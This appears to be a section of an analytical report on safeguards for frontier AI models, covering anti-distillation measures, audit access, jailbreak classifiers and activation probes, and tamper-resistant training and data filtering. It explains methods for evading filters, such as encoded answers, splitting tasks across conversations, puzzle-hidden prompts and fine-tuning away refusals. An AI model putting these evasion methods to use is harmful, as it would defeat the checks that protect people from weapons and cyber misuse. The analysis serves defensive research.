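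Mistakes would be common even with a good detector. Suppose 100 of a service's 100,000 accounts belong to copiers. A detector that catches every copier, with a false alarm rate of 0.3%, would also flag about 300 honest accounts. Three-quarters of the customers who receive worse answers would be innocent, with no way of finding out why. Now that the agencies have published the idea, any heavy user may wonder whether a poor answer was deliberate.

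Copiers, however, may well notice such countermeasures. The agencies report that the accused companies run sophisticated quality checks to detect them. A copier can ask the same question from several accounts and compare the answers, which an ordinary customer has little reason to do.

Altered answers could also spoil research. The agencies recommend telling safety researchers and outside evaluators about any changes, but an evaluator who sends thousands of similar test questions looks much like someone trying to copy the model. To be exempt from altered answers, evaluators would have to identify themselves to the company they are evaluating, and then they could not be sure of getting the same answers as everyone else.

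Anthropic's published measures focus on blocking attempts to copy its models. They include the restrictions on reasoning described earlier, a classifier that blocks attempts to extract that reasoning, and lower usage limits for accounts that keep trying. In *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*, 许 gives the classifier's false alarm rate as under 0.1%. Since September 24, 2026, Anthropic has also charged for requests that sufficiently accurate safeguards block, so it occasionally charges honest customers for requests blocked by mistake.

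Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) estimates, from early evidence, that copiers now harvest 90 to 99% less data. The company's statement in Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) makes clear that the figure refers to reasoning tokens, so it doesn't mean that copiers collect 90% fewer ordinary answers. Anthropic can also count only the extraction it detects.

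Anthropic has said publicly that these measures cost it meaningful revenue, because the copiers it turned away would have paid for trillions of tokens. A provider that ignores distillation keeps that revenue, at least for a while. Anthropic also acknowledges that copiers can move to a less protected model, in which case one company's efforts may achieve little.

Restrictions can hurt research and ordinary business too. The Frontier Model Forum warns against discouraging legitimate uses, including distillation that the developer has authorised. In *The United States Needs a Strategic Response to Adversarial AI Distillation*, Maldonado asks policymakers to take the threat seriously but avoid harming the wider AI industry.

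The developers' main safety argument for these measures is that a copy may acquire a model's abilities without its safeguards. Anthropic cites Zhipu, the company behind Z.AI, as an example and alleges that it copied the cyber capabilities of leading US models.

### What auditors and users cannot see

Secrecy also makes it harder for outsiders to check that a model is safe. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) compares what outside auditors can learn with different kinds of access. Auditors who can only send prompts may find that a model behaves badly, but they have difficulty showing that it doesn't. With the weights, activations and gradients, they can search for failures much more efficiently, examine how the model reaches an answer, and retrain it to see whether it has dangerous abilities that its refusals hide. Casper and colleagues also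 wanted auditors to see training methods, data and internal test results, so that they would know where to look for problems.

Kerckhoffs's principle suggests that a model should remain safe even if its weights leak. An auditor without the weights cannot test whether it would, because a thief who has them can compute gradients and retrain the model. The audit measures safety on the assumption that the weights stay secret. If they leak, the thief may be the first outsider able to look for certain flaws.

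Ordinary customers know even less, because they can't tell from a chat window whether the provider has changed the model, compressed it or added a hidden instruction. The restrictions on logprobs that protected the final layer also made it much harder to check for such changes using the method Finlayson and colleagues proposed. Because countermeasures are also secret, a customer whose answers get worse can't tell whether the model has changed or the provider suspects them of copying.

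Defenders of secrecy reply that auditors can have access without the public having it. Casper's group describes several ways to do this. A company can run the auditors' calculations on its own servers and return the results, so the weights never leave them. It can let auditors work in a secure room on site. It can also bind them to confidentiality by contract, as companies do with the accountants who examine their books.

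Such arrangements have risks, because an interface that returns gradients or activations provides the kind of information that extraction attacks such as Hasan and Vassilev's require. But a company can limit the number of queries, record them all and check who the auditors are, none of which it can do with a public API. The additional risk therefore seems manageable and is no reason to exclude auditors altogether.

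A more serious weakness is that companies can usually refuse access. Chen and Li cite a September 2026 Financial Times report that Anthropic had declined to submit its latest model for pre-release testing by Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body. Even when a company agrees, the public has to trust the auditors' report. Controlled access answers the objection that secrecy prevents independent testing, but only if companies have to grant it and auditors may publish what they find, including how much they were allowed to see.

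### How much time secrecy buys

The best open-weight models trail the best closed ones by some months, which limits how long secrecy can keep a new ability from attackers. Suppose a new closed model can find a kind of software flaw that no open-weight model can, and open-weight models catch up six months later. If the closed model's weights leak after one month, attackers get this ability five months early. A leak after seven months would help them little, because they could already have downloaded an open-weight model with the same ability.

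A few months can still be valuable if defenders use them. A developer can give the new model to the people who maintain important software, so that they can find and fix flaws before attackers have a comparable model. Secrecy provides this time, but doesn't reduce the danger afterwards. It helps less against dangers that nobody can fix in a few months. For instance, helping someone make a biological weapon would be about as harmful half a year later.

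The length of the delay may depend on distillation. Effective defences should slow the Chinese companies down if the US agencies are right that copying is the core of those companies' strategy, but will make little difference if the Chinese government is right about self-reliance. The progress of open-weight models in 2027 will give some evidence of which is right, as long as Anthropic's reported reduction lasts and copiers don't just move to other providers.

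Secrecy protects an unreleased model better than a released one, because outsiders can't distil a model they can't query. They would have to steal the weights or get its outputs from someone inside. Once the model is on sale, others can begin to copy its abilities by training on its answers, even if the weights stay safe. Once an open-weight model can do the same things, users the provider has banned can switch to it, and the provider's monitoring covers only the people who choose to stay.

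## Filters on inputs and outputs as a basis for safety

Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, but attackers keep finding jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to answer anyway. Developers add filters, which are separate checks on a model's inputs and outputs, to catch what the training misses. Filters have become more accurate and much cheaper since early 2025.

### Scores, thresholds and false alarms

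Most filters are classifiers, which are models trained to sort inputs into categories. A classifier examines the user's request, the answer as the main model writes it, or the main model's activations, and scores how likely the content is to be harmful. If the score exceeds a threshold chosen by the operator, the service refuses, stops the answer partway or passes the request to a weaker model.

Lowering the threshold catches more harmful requests but also blocks more harmless ones. Suppose a service receives 10 million requests a day, of which 100 are harmful, and its filter performs like this:

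| Threshold | Harmful requests caught | Harmless requests blocked | Share of blocked requests that are harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 80 | 5,000 (0.05%) | 1.6% |
| 0.7 | 95 | 38,000 (0.38%) | 0.25% |
| 0.5 | 99 | 200,000 (2%) | 0.05% |

At the middle threshold, the filter blocks 400 harmless requests for every harmful one, although its false-alarm rate is under half a percent. Systems for detecting people who copy models have the same problem, but it is worse here because harmful requests are rarer. The operator can't treat a blocked request as proof of bad intent, and a catch rate means little without its false-alarm rate.

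### Constitutional Classifiers

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes a filter that Anthropic built to keep its models from helping with weapons of mass destruction. The "constitution" is a plain-language list of permitted and forbidden subjects. For chemical weapons, it permits explaining the properties of household chemicals and forbids explaining how to purify restricted ones. A language model writes example requests and answers for each subject, and the developers add translations, paraphrases and known styles of jailbreak. They use these examples to train two classifiers. One checks the request, and the other rescores the answer after every token so that the service can stop it midway. To cover a new danger, the developers edit the list and retrain the classifiers.

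The paper's best-known results come from two different versions:

| | Prototype | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Chemical weapons |
| Tested by | People, for more than 3,000 estimated hours | Automated jailbreak attempts |
| Result | Nobody got answers to all ten forbidden questions | Jailbreak success fell from 86% to under 5% |
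| Effect on ordinary traffic | About 44% refused | Refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points |

Anthropic invited 405 people to attack the prototype, about 183 of whom actively took part, and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, meaning one that works on most questions in a subject. An answer counted if it had at least half the detail that an unguarded model would give. No one found a universal jailbreak, but the prototype refused 44% of requests, which is too many for a commercial service. The later version was practical, adding 23.7% to computing costs, but the volunteers never attacked it. The paper therefore doesn't show that a practical filter can withstand thousands of hours of human effort. The later version's 0.38-point increase in refusals is also based on only 5,000 conversations, or about 19 extra refusals.

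One reported attack at first looked like a complete success, but it was due to a programming error that let up to 128 more tokens through after the classifier had triggered. An accurate filter is of little use if the surrounding software doesn't act on its scores promptly.

A year later, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, reported three changes. They replaced the two classifiers with one that reads the request and the answer together, because some answers look harmless to anyone who hasn't seen the question. They also put a cheap classifier in front of the expensive one, so that only suspicious exchanges need the full check. Finally, they replaced the cheap classifier with a probe, a very small classifier that reads the main model's activations. The paper compares the four designs:

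| Design | Computing cost (oldest design = 100) | Serious weaknesses found | Attempts by testers | Ordinary requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for request and answer | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| One classifier for both | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Cheap classifier, then expensive one | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then expensive classifier | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

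A serious weakness here means an attack that got the model to answer more than five of eight forbidden questions in at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours attacking the final design, and none of their attacks got it to answer all eight.

The large saving in computation is well established, but the gain in security is less certain. At the previous design's rate, 198,000 attempts would have turned up one or two serious weaknesses, so finding one is not clearly an improvement. Even at the oldest design's rate, they would have turned up only about four. Cunningham and colleagues also compare their refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% from 2025, but their own version of the older design had a rate of only 0.073%. They add in a footnote that experts outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for the third design after substantial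 effort.

### Probes that read activations

A linear probe multiplies each number in an activation vector by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total to a probability. If the activations are (2, −1, 3) and the probe's weights are (0.5, 1, 0.2), the total is 1 − 1 + 0.6 = 0.6. The logistic function, 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), converts this to a probability of about 0.65. Real probes read thousands of activations, often from every layer. Anthropic's probe also averages its totals over neighbouring tokens, so that one odd word doesn't block an answer.

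Probes need little extra computation because the main model has already computed the activations. For a model with 46 layers and a hidden dimension of 4,096, Cunningham's group estimates that a probe needs about 377,000 operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, needs about 8 billion, or roughly 20,000 times as many. The probe also makes different mistakes from a classifier that reads the text, so combining their scores worked better than using either alone.

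Google DeepMind has deployed probes in Gemini to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) found that their best probe was about as accurate as a language model used as a classifier, at less than one ten-thousandth of the cost to run. Sending the uncertain 8% of cases to a language model reduced errors further, though the margins of error were wide. Earlier types of probe, trained on short prompts, did badly on long ones, so the team redesigned them. The team's methods did not significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks, in which the attacker keeps adjusting to what the filter blocks.

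A more recent paper from Reflection AI, *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026), tests a probe on Beam, the company's 501-billion-parameter model. The probe has a memory of earlier tokens and was trained on over a million labelled passages from the work of AI agents. With the alarm set to flag at most 5% of a deliberately difficult set of harmless sessions, the probe detected 93.1% of harmful passages, compared with 72.7% for a monitor that used the language model Kimi K3 to read the text. Running the probe on one additional GPU slowed Beam's output by only 0.6% with 64 simultaneous users.

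Alfano and colleagues also replayed recorded attacks on Beam and estimated that the probe would have cut the attacks' success rate from 8.27% to 0.56%. They counted an attack as blocked if the probe flagged it at any point before the answer ended. Because the attacks were recorded, the attackers could not adapt to the probe, and Google's probes did poorly against attackers who adapted.

A probe works only on the model it was trained for, because the third number in a hidden state means one thing in Beam and something else in Gemini. A developer therefore has to train a new probe for each new model, and probably after any substantial retraining. An outside company that sees only text can't run a probe, but it can run a text classifier on any model's text, which may justify the classifier's higher cost for a customer who wants an independent check.

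### Filters in use in late 2026

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, with classifiers for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation. When a classifier flagged a request, the older and weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead, and the user saw a notice. Anthropic said this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. A false alarm does less harm when the request is rerouted than when it is refused, because the customer still gets an answer, so the company could set a lower threshold for flagging requests.

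Anthropic set the threshold very cautiously. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a "safety margin" of probably harmless requests that the classifiers block so that fewer dangerous ones get through. Fortune (2026) reported that Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who had recently joined the company, called the safeguards "a little too trigger-happy for launch". At first, almost all biology questions went to the weaker model. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), a rewritten constitution and a retrained classifier cut this rerouting by about 85% in August, mostly by letting through everyday questions about health and education.

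Researchers at Amazon bypassed Fable 5's filters and got it to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. On June 12, the US government responded by putting export controls on Fable 5 and on Mythos 5, a version with fewer filters for approved users. Anthropic suspended both models for everyone because it couldn't verify customers' nationality. It maintained that weaker models could do everything the researchers had reported. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day with a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also flags more harmless requests during routine programming.

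Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* gives the current rules, which also cover Fable 5.2:

| What the classifiers flag | What happens |
|---|---|
| Offensive cybersecurity techniques | Opus 4.8 answers |
| Biology that could serve medicine or weapons, such as virology and drug design | Opus 5 answers |
| Some work on building frontier language models | Opus 5 answers |
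| Attempts to extract the model's reasoning | The service blocks the request |

The classifiers check everything the model reads, including files and search results, so a web page can trigger a switch. The switch is automatic in the apps, but API customers have to set it up themselves. Otherwise, any request that triggers the classifiers stops.

Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes Anthropic's statement at launch that it would limit the model's effectiveness for work on language models without telling the user. This raised the same problem as secretly giving suspected copiers worse answers. Under the current rules, the switch is meant to be visible.

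OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a similar combination of safeguards for GPT-6 Astra: trained refusals, classifiers that run during use, and later reviews for abuse. Since GPT-5.6, OpenAI has used classifiers that read activations. Its main published figure is that Astra refuses 91.5% of requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI lists this under improvements to the model itself, so it doesn't show how much the filters add. OpenAI warned customers that the checks might interrupt legitimate work, including long tasks with no obvious connection to cybersecurity.

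### Encoded and divided answers

Some researchers doubt that filters can ever guarantee safety. Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) point out in *LLM Censorship* that a harmful text stays harmful after encoding if the recipient can decode it. Suppose a model can answer only "red" or "blue", and "blue" is forbidden. If the user and the model are using a code that swaps the two words, "red" means "blue". A filter without access to the code can't determine which meaning is intended, so it has to block both answers or allow both.

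The proof extends this to texts of any limited length. Some code turns forbidden texts into permitted ones, no matter how the provider divides the two. A filter that had to rule out every possible code would therefore have to block everything.

This argument assumes that the model can apply the code accurately, that the user can reverse it and that the filter doesn't have access to it. The last assumption is the easiest to attack in practice, because the user normally has to explain the code to the model. A filter that processes the request along with the answer, as Anthropic's 2026 design does, may detect that explanation. Glukhov and colleagues accept that their proof doesn't cover such filters, but reply that predicting what a complicated set of instructions will do can be as hard as carrying them out.

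Disguising an answer also tends to make it worse. Cunningham's group tested two attacks that had worked against Anthropic's older filter. Claude Opus 4's score on a set of difficult science questions fell from 74.2% to 49% with one attack and 32.3% with the other, so an attacker who gets past the filter this way is using a much less capable model. But the gap between the two scores suggests that other attacks might reduce the model's performance less.

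Glukhov's group also argues that users can evade filters by dividing a task. A harmful program may consist of parts that all have ordinary uses, and a user who requests them in separate conversations receives only permitted answers. A filter that judges each conversation separately can't prevent this, however accurate it is. Even a model that may answer only "yes" or "no" can reveal any text one bit at a time.

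But the user has to know how the parts fit together, and someone who knows that may not need much help. Extracting text one bit at a time is also slow. At 8 bits per character, a text of 1,000 characters would take 8,000 requests, and the provider would have a good chance of noticing them. Glukhov and colleagues conclude that providers should treat misuse as a security problem and control who has access and what users do over time, instead of relying on a better classifier.

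Providers have begun to monitor more than single conversations. Anthropic keeps all traffic to Fable 5 and models of similar ability for 30 days, partly to find attacks spread over many requests. OpenAI's monitoring uses more context for users it considers high-risk. These measures address a weakness that no filter on single conversations could fix, but they also take some privacy from honest customers.

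### Why a cheap filter can miss a hidden request

Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, proved a limit on filters that check only prompts. For any sufficiently varied source of innocent prompts, there is a language model and a way to write harmful prompts for it that no filter running much faster than the model can tell from the innocent ones.

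The proof relies on time-lock puzzles, which take a long calculation to solve but which their maker can answer at once. One such puzzle uses repeated squaring. Start with 2, square it ten times, and after each step keep only the remainder on division by 77:

4, 16, 25, 9, 4, 16, 25, 9, 4, 16

The answer is 16. Someone who knows that 77 = 7 × 11 can take a shortcut. They multiply 7 − 1 by 11 − 1 to get 60, note that 2¹⁰ = 1,024 leaves a remainder of 4 on division by 60, and calculate 2⁴ = 16. If the number has hundreds of digits and the puzzle requires billions of squarings, the shortcut still takes well under a second. Cryptographers know of no way for someone without the factors to avoid doing the squarings one after another, even with many computers, and the theorem assumes that no such way exists.

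The argument then has four steps:

1. The attacker makes a puzzle and encrypts a harmful request, using the puzzle's answer as the key. To anyone who hasn't solved the puzzle, the result looks like random numbers.
2. The attacker has a language model write an innocent prompt, but supplies the disguised request in place of the random numbers that normally decide its choice of words.
3. The target model works back from the words of the prompt to those numbers, solves the puzzle, decrypts the request and answers it.
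4. A filter with much less computing time can't solve the puzzle, so it can't distinguish this prompt from an ordinary one.

The theorem shows only that such a model exists. Ball and colleagues built the decoding routine in step 3 into their model, and acknowledge that its behaviour is contrived. But they argue that weaknesses in cryptography have often looked artificial until someone exploited them. Still, the result doesn't show how often filters on existing models fail.

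The first theorem also covers only filters on prompts. A filter on outputs can still recognise an openly harmful answer to a hidden request. A second theorem covers outputs whose harm is itself hard to judge, such as a business plan that quietly steers a company away from certain clients. It shows that an output filter can fail on these even if it has more computing time than the model. But the proof again uses a specially constructed case, in which the harm depends on a puzzle hidden in the text.

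Ball and colleagues conclude that filters outside a model cannot make it safe without access to its internals. Probes have some of that access because they read the model's activations. The model in the proof has to decrypt the harmful request before it can answer, and from then on its activations depend on the decrypted text. A probe could in principle detect the request at that point without having to decrypt it, though nobody has proved that it would.

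### Making attacks slow and expensive

A filter can be useful without catching everything. At the launch of Fable 5, Anthropic said that preventing every universal jailbreak was probably impossible, and that it aimed to make any remaining ones slow and costly enough to detect before anyone uses them at scale. Outside testers had found no universal jailbreaks in more than 1,000 hours of testing, although the UK's AI Security Institute had made progress towards one in a short trial.

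Sharma and colleagues support this approach with a simple calculation. Suppose a dangerous project has ten steps and an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer about each one. The chance of getting all ten is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%. This overstates the protection because it assumes that the steps are independent and that the attacker never retries. But each retry gives the provider another opportunity to notice the attacker and close the account.

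The impossibility results don't refute this reply, because they rule out a perfect filter but show little about how much effort it takes to get past an imperfect one. A stronger objection is that only the first attacker has to make the effort. The one serious weakness in Cunningham's final system took about 30 hours to find, but if someone published it, other attackers could skip that work. The filter then helps only if the provider learns of the attack and blocks it quickly, as Anthropic did with the Amazon technique.

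### The same weights without the filter

Neither such repairs nor the filter itself applies to stolen weights, because the weight files contain no instruction to run the filter. For example, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) says that both products use the same underlying model. Fable has strong filters for cybersecurity and biology, and approved organisations can apply for Mythos to do work that those filters would block. Someone who stole Fable's weights could run them without the filters or anyone's approval.

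Activation probes don't change this, even though they read the model's internals. Reflection AI's probe has about 350,000 parameters, less than a millionth as many as Beam, and Beam answers the same way whether or not the probe is running. A leak of the weights could even weaken the filter on the original service, because outsiders could compute the activations the probe reads and study where it is likely to fail.

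After a leak, filters still have some value when honest operators run them. A company that offers an open-weight model to the public can check requests on its own servers, and most of its customers will never try to avoid the check. A developer could also release encrypted weights only to an approved program that includes the filter. The filter would then be much harder to remove, but it would depend on the same hardware protections that researchers defeated with a few hundred dollars' worth of parts. A filter does not satisfy Kerckhoffs's principle against someone who holds readable weights, however low its error rates were on the provider's servers.

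## Safeguards trained into the weights

A copy of a model's weights keeps the effects of safety training but not the provider's filters. Whoever holds the copy can change the weights, though, so a safeguard trained into them protects only to the extent that it is hard to remove.

### How easily refusals disappear

Refusal training changes how a model answers but leaves most of its earlier learning intact. *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation* (2026) cites research showing that models represent refusal as a single direction in their activations, which may help explain why a small change to the weights can undo refusal training.

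*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 open-weight models with up to 8 billion parameters against nine ways of altering a model. It scored answers to harmful requests from 0 for a refusal to 1 for a specific and convincing answer. It counted a result only if the model lost at most a tenth of its score on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning. Every model scored above 0.74 after at least one alteration, and the undefended models with 7 or 8 billion parameters reached 0.86 to 0.90. Larger models were no more resistant. Training on just 64 harmful examples brought Llama 3 70B to 0.93.

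Without the limit on lost ability, the Qwen3-8B version with the highest harmfulness score got only 18% on MMLU-Pro, down from 59%, so it would answer dangerous questions but probably not well. Training on harmless data also raised the harmfulness scores, so refusals can weaken by accident.

### Training against an imitation attacker

Some researchers try to remove dangerous knowledge instead of teaching the model to withhold it. In a common method called RMU, the developer trains the model so that dangerous text produces meaningless activations while other text produces the usual ones. Researchers usually measure the result with WMDP, a multiple-choice test of expert knowledge related to biological, chemical and cyber weapons, on which random guessing scores about 25%. The questions are not dangerous themselves, but a model that can't answer them probably lacks the dangerous knowledge too.

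RMU lowers WMDP scores, but retraining brings them back. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, therefore developed TAR, which prepares a model for retraining by simulating it:

1. The developer first applies an ordinary unlearning method, so that the model starts with a low WMDP score.
2. In the inner loop, the developer retrains a temporary copy of the model for 64 steps, as an attacker would.
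3. The developer calculates how to change the copy's weights so that the attack would have failed.
4. In the outer loop, the developer makes that change to the original weights, along with another that preserves harmless abilities. The developer then discards the copy and starts again, 750 times in all.

Written as a formula, the developer looks for the weights θ that minimise

λ₁ × (average of L_attack(attack(θ))) + λ₂ × L_harmless(θ)

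Here attack(θ) stands for the weights after a simulated attack. L_attack is low when the attacked copy is useless for the dangerous subject, and L_harmless is low when the original model still works well on other text. The two λs set the balance between these aims.

Calculating step 3 exactly would require tracing each weight's effect through all 64 steps of retraining. Tamirisa's group used a shortcut that treats the attack as a fixed shift. Suppose an attack moves one weight from 2.0 to 2.3, and the attacked copy would be less useful if that weight were 2.2. The developer lowers the original weight to 1.9, assuming the next attack will again add 0.3.

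The group also had to decide what counts as a failed attack. When they trained the model to maximise the attacker's error, the error rose sharply in the first few steps and then fell again. Training the attacked copy to spread its probabilities evenly over every possible next token worked better.

They tested TAR on Llama 3 8B with up to 26 attacks, most of them 500 steps long:

| WMDP subject | Score without a defence | RMU, average after attacks | TAR, before attacks | TAR, average after attacks | General knowledge, without and with TAR |
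|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 70.5% | 64.9% | 28.1% | 35.2% | 67.3%, 54.7% |
| Chemistry | 47.8% | 46.0% | 28.4% | 27.1% | 68.2%, 56.5% |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4% | 42.2% | 23.6% | 28.6% | 68.2%, 60.7% |

TAR kept the scores near chance but lowered general knowledge by about 11 points. It protected refusals much less. After retraining, jailbreaks succeeded 63.9% of the time against the TAR model and 72.5% against the ordinary one.

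### How far the claims depended on the attacks

An earlier version of the paper had claimed resistance to 5,000 steps of retraining. *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2024) reran three of the original attacks on the released biology model five times each, changing only the random seed. In the original tests, two of these attacks had failed completely and the third had reached about 45%. In the reruns, the best result for each attack was above 60%, close to the undefended model's score.

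The original figures were within the range that Qi's group measured, but an average over attacks overstates the protection because an attacker can run an attack several times and keep the best result. If each attempt had a 30% chance of success, at least one of five attempts would succeed 83% of the time.

Much of TAR's resistance came from a surge in the attacker's error at the start of retraining, and a more gradual start largely prevented that surge. Retraining on harmless biology also recovered much of the WMDP score. An earlier release of the model scored above 45% without any retraining when the questions came in its usual chat format. The next release fixed this, but it often answered questions such as "What is microbiology?" with nonsense. It scored 4.8% on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, compared with 74.4% for the original model.

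Qi and colleagues found similar problems with another defence, RepNoise, and concluded that developers should state exactly which attacks a safeguard can withstand. They compare this to the rating of safes, where the grade TL-15 means that an expert with common tools needs more than 15 minutes to get in. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) puts the idea in mathematical form:

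τ = the smallest number of steps t after which the average loss on the attack data is at most ε

A claim that a model resists 5,000 steps means that τ is above 5,000 for a particular attack, dataset and error level ε. τ may be much lower for a different attack.

Newer defences have not solved the problem. Hossain's group applied seven of them, including TAR, to three models, and none withstood the whole set of attacks while keeping the model useful. One of them, Booster, lowered the harmfulness score of Qwen3-8B from 0.56 to 0.07 under a deliberately weak attack, so it may help against accidental damage. Under a full-strength attack, every version of it scored at least 0.82. Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, raised the success rate of attacks on defended models from under 10% to between 16% and 96% without retraining.

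*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) estimates that an attack on a defence that holds for thousands of training steps may still take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. It also reports that gpt-oss was the only frontier open-weight model known to have had published tests of harmful retraining before release. For most of the others, the public doesn't know how well the safeguards hold.

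### Leaving dangerous material out of the training data

A developer can also keep a model from learning dangerous material in the first place. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on data without texts related to biological weapons. Their filter had two stages:

1. A program searched each document for terms on a list that a language model had compiled from papers on dangerous biology. About 92% of the documents contained too few of these terms to need further checks.
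2. A small classifier read the remaining documents and removed those it judged dangerous.

The filtering took less than 1% of the computation used for training. The strictest version skipped the classifier and removed every document that the word list flagged, about 8% of the main training data.

O'Brien's group then retrained the models on 305 million tokens of text about the removed subjects, for up to 10,000 steps. The filtered models resisted more than ten times as much retraining as models with the best earlier defences. Training on ordinary encyclopedia articles did not bring the knowledge back. The same training quickly undid another defence, circuit breaking, which scrambles a model's activations on dangerous text. The researchers saw no loss of general knowledge, common sense or reading ability in the filtered models.

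The filtering study measured dangerous knowledge more strictly than most. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on the standard WMDP biology test, so the study left out questions that other models could answer from the answer choices alone. It also had models rate each answer separately. But the models it tested were small, had no chat training and scored only about 50% on the standard test before filtering. A frontier model knows far more related science and might learn the missing part faster. *Removing Information Content* makes the general point that a model that lacks information won't necessarily be slow to learn it.

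The 10,000-step attack took only about 17 hours on two GPUs, and the essay *tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit* puts its cost at around $200. O'Brien and colleagues expect good training data to be the greater obstacle, since the WMDP datasets and tests cost over $200,000 to make. That expense would deter an amateur more than a government, and would deter no one once somebody shared a suitable dataset.

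Filtering fails when the user supplies the missing information. O'Brien's group wrote 1,000 questions based on abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models answered well when the prompt included the relevant abstract. Adding circuit breaking prevented the models from doing this, but no combination of defences held up when an attacker both retrained the model and supplied the text. The researchers argue that someone who can find the right text may not need the model. That is less reassuring if the hard part is combining many papers into a workable plan.

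Filtering also seems to work better for knowledge than for behaviour. When other researchers removed toxic and harmful text from training data, their models were sometimes easier to jailbreak. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a model needs specific documents to learn a laboratory technique, but can pick up rudeness or a willingness to obey from almost any text.

### When useful and dangerous knowledge overlap

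The main objection to filtering is that much dangerous knowledge is also useful. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of vaccine manufacture, which draws on some of the same knowledge as biological weapons. Anthropic calls filtering "a blunt instrument" because it produces one model with one fixed set of abilities. Filters also make mistakes. When O'Brien's classifier catches 98% of the dangerous documents, only 44% of the documents it flags are dangerous, according to *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025).

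One reply is to filter individual tokens instead of whole documents, as *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) proposes. Another is to make use of the weakness of filtered models. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a provider could train its hosted model without dangerous knowledge, then give it access to a database of the missing material when it works for trusted users.

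A third reply is to let the model learn everything but confine the dangerous part to weights that the developer can delete. Shilov's group reserved some of a model's neurons and attention heads for biology. During training, articles labelled as biology changed only the reserved weights, and the model processed articles labelled as other subjects without using those weights. Deleting the reserved weights then removed most of the model's knowledge of biology.

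Roland's group extended this to several subjects with a method called GRAM, which adds a small module for each subject to every layer. A text on virology always updates the virology module but only sometimes updates the general weights. One training run with four modules gives 16 possible models, depending on which modules the developer keeps. The group also found that GRAM removed knowledge far better than filtering when only half the data had labels. A filter lets unlabelled dangerous text through, but with GRAM much of what the model learns from that text still ends up in the right module.

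Both methods require training a new model. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (Jin, Ma and colleagues, 2026) instead adapts existing models made up of many "experts", blocks of weights that the model uses selectively. Its method, REX, adds new experts, trains the model to use them for dangerous subjects, deletes them, and then applies a light version of RMU to what remains. On Qwen3.5, a model with 35 billion parameters, this lowered the WMDP biology score from 83.2% to 32.4% and the general knowledge score from 82.4% to 77.2%. Across the three models tested, biology and health subjects made up 15% of the general knowledge questions but accounted for 57% to 75% of the drop in that score. Useful and dangerous knowledge therefore do overlap, but mostly in neighbouring subjects.

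These methods have faced very different amounts of retraining:

| Method | Model size | Retraining in the test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering (O'Brien and colleagues) | 6.9 billion | 305 million tokens on the removed subjects | Substantial resistance throughout |
| Reserved weights (Shilov and colleagues) | 254 million | Until the model had relearned biology | 92 million tokens, the same as for strict filtering; 13 million for RMU |
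| GRAM (Roland and colleagues) | 50 million to 5 billion | About 0.5 million tokens on the removed subject | Roughly as resistant as filtering |
| REX (Jin and colleagues) | 35 billion | 250 million tokens of general instructions, before the final deletion | WMDP biology rose from 32.4% to 42.8%; with RMU alone, from 44.1% to 78.3% |

In the REX experiment, Jin's group put the dangerous experts back before this training and deleted them again afterwards, so the experts could absorb any dangerous knowledge the model relearned. A developer can do this before release, but an attacker who downloads the finished model would train it without those experts, and the experiment doesn't show how quickly the knowledge would then return. Roland and colleagues expect that an attacker who uses much more data would also partly recover the dangerous knowledge from a model trained with GRAM. Anthropic hasn't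 used GRAM in its production models.

Removable knowledge also protects against theft only if the thief gets the reduced model. A company that serves the full model to approved customers has to store the dangerous modules, and an intruder who copies them with the rest gets the full model. Keeping the modules on separate, better-guarded machines would help. In Roland's 800-million-parameter model, each module had only 49 million parameters, so the company would have much less to guard.

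None of these replies fully answers the objection for cybersecurity. A filter can remove papers about attack techniques from the training data, but finding a flaw in a program depends largely on understanding programs, and few developers would train a model without that understanding.

### Safeguards in stolen and distilled copies

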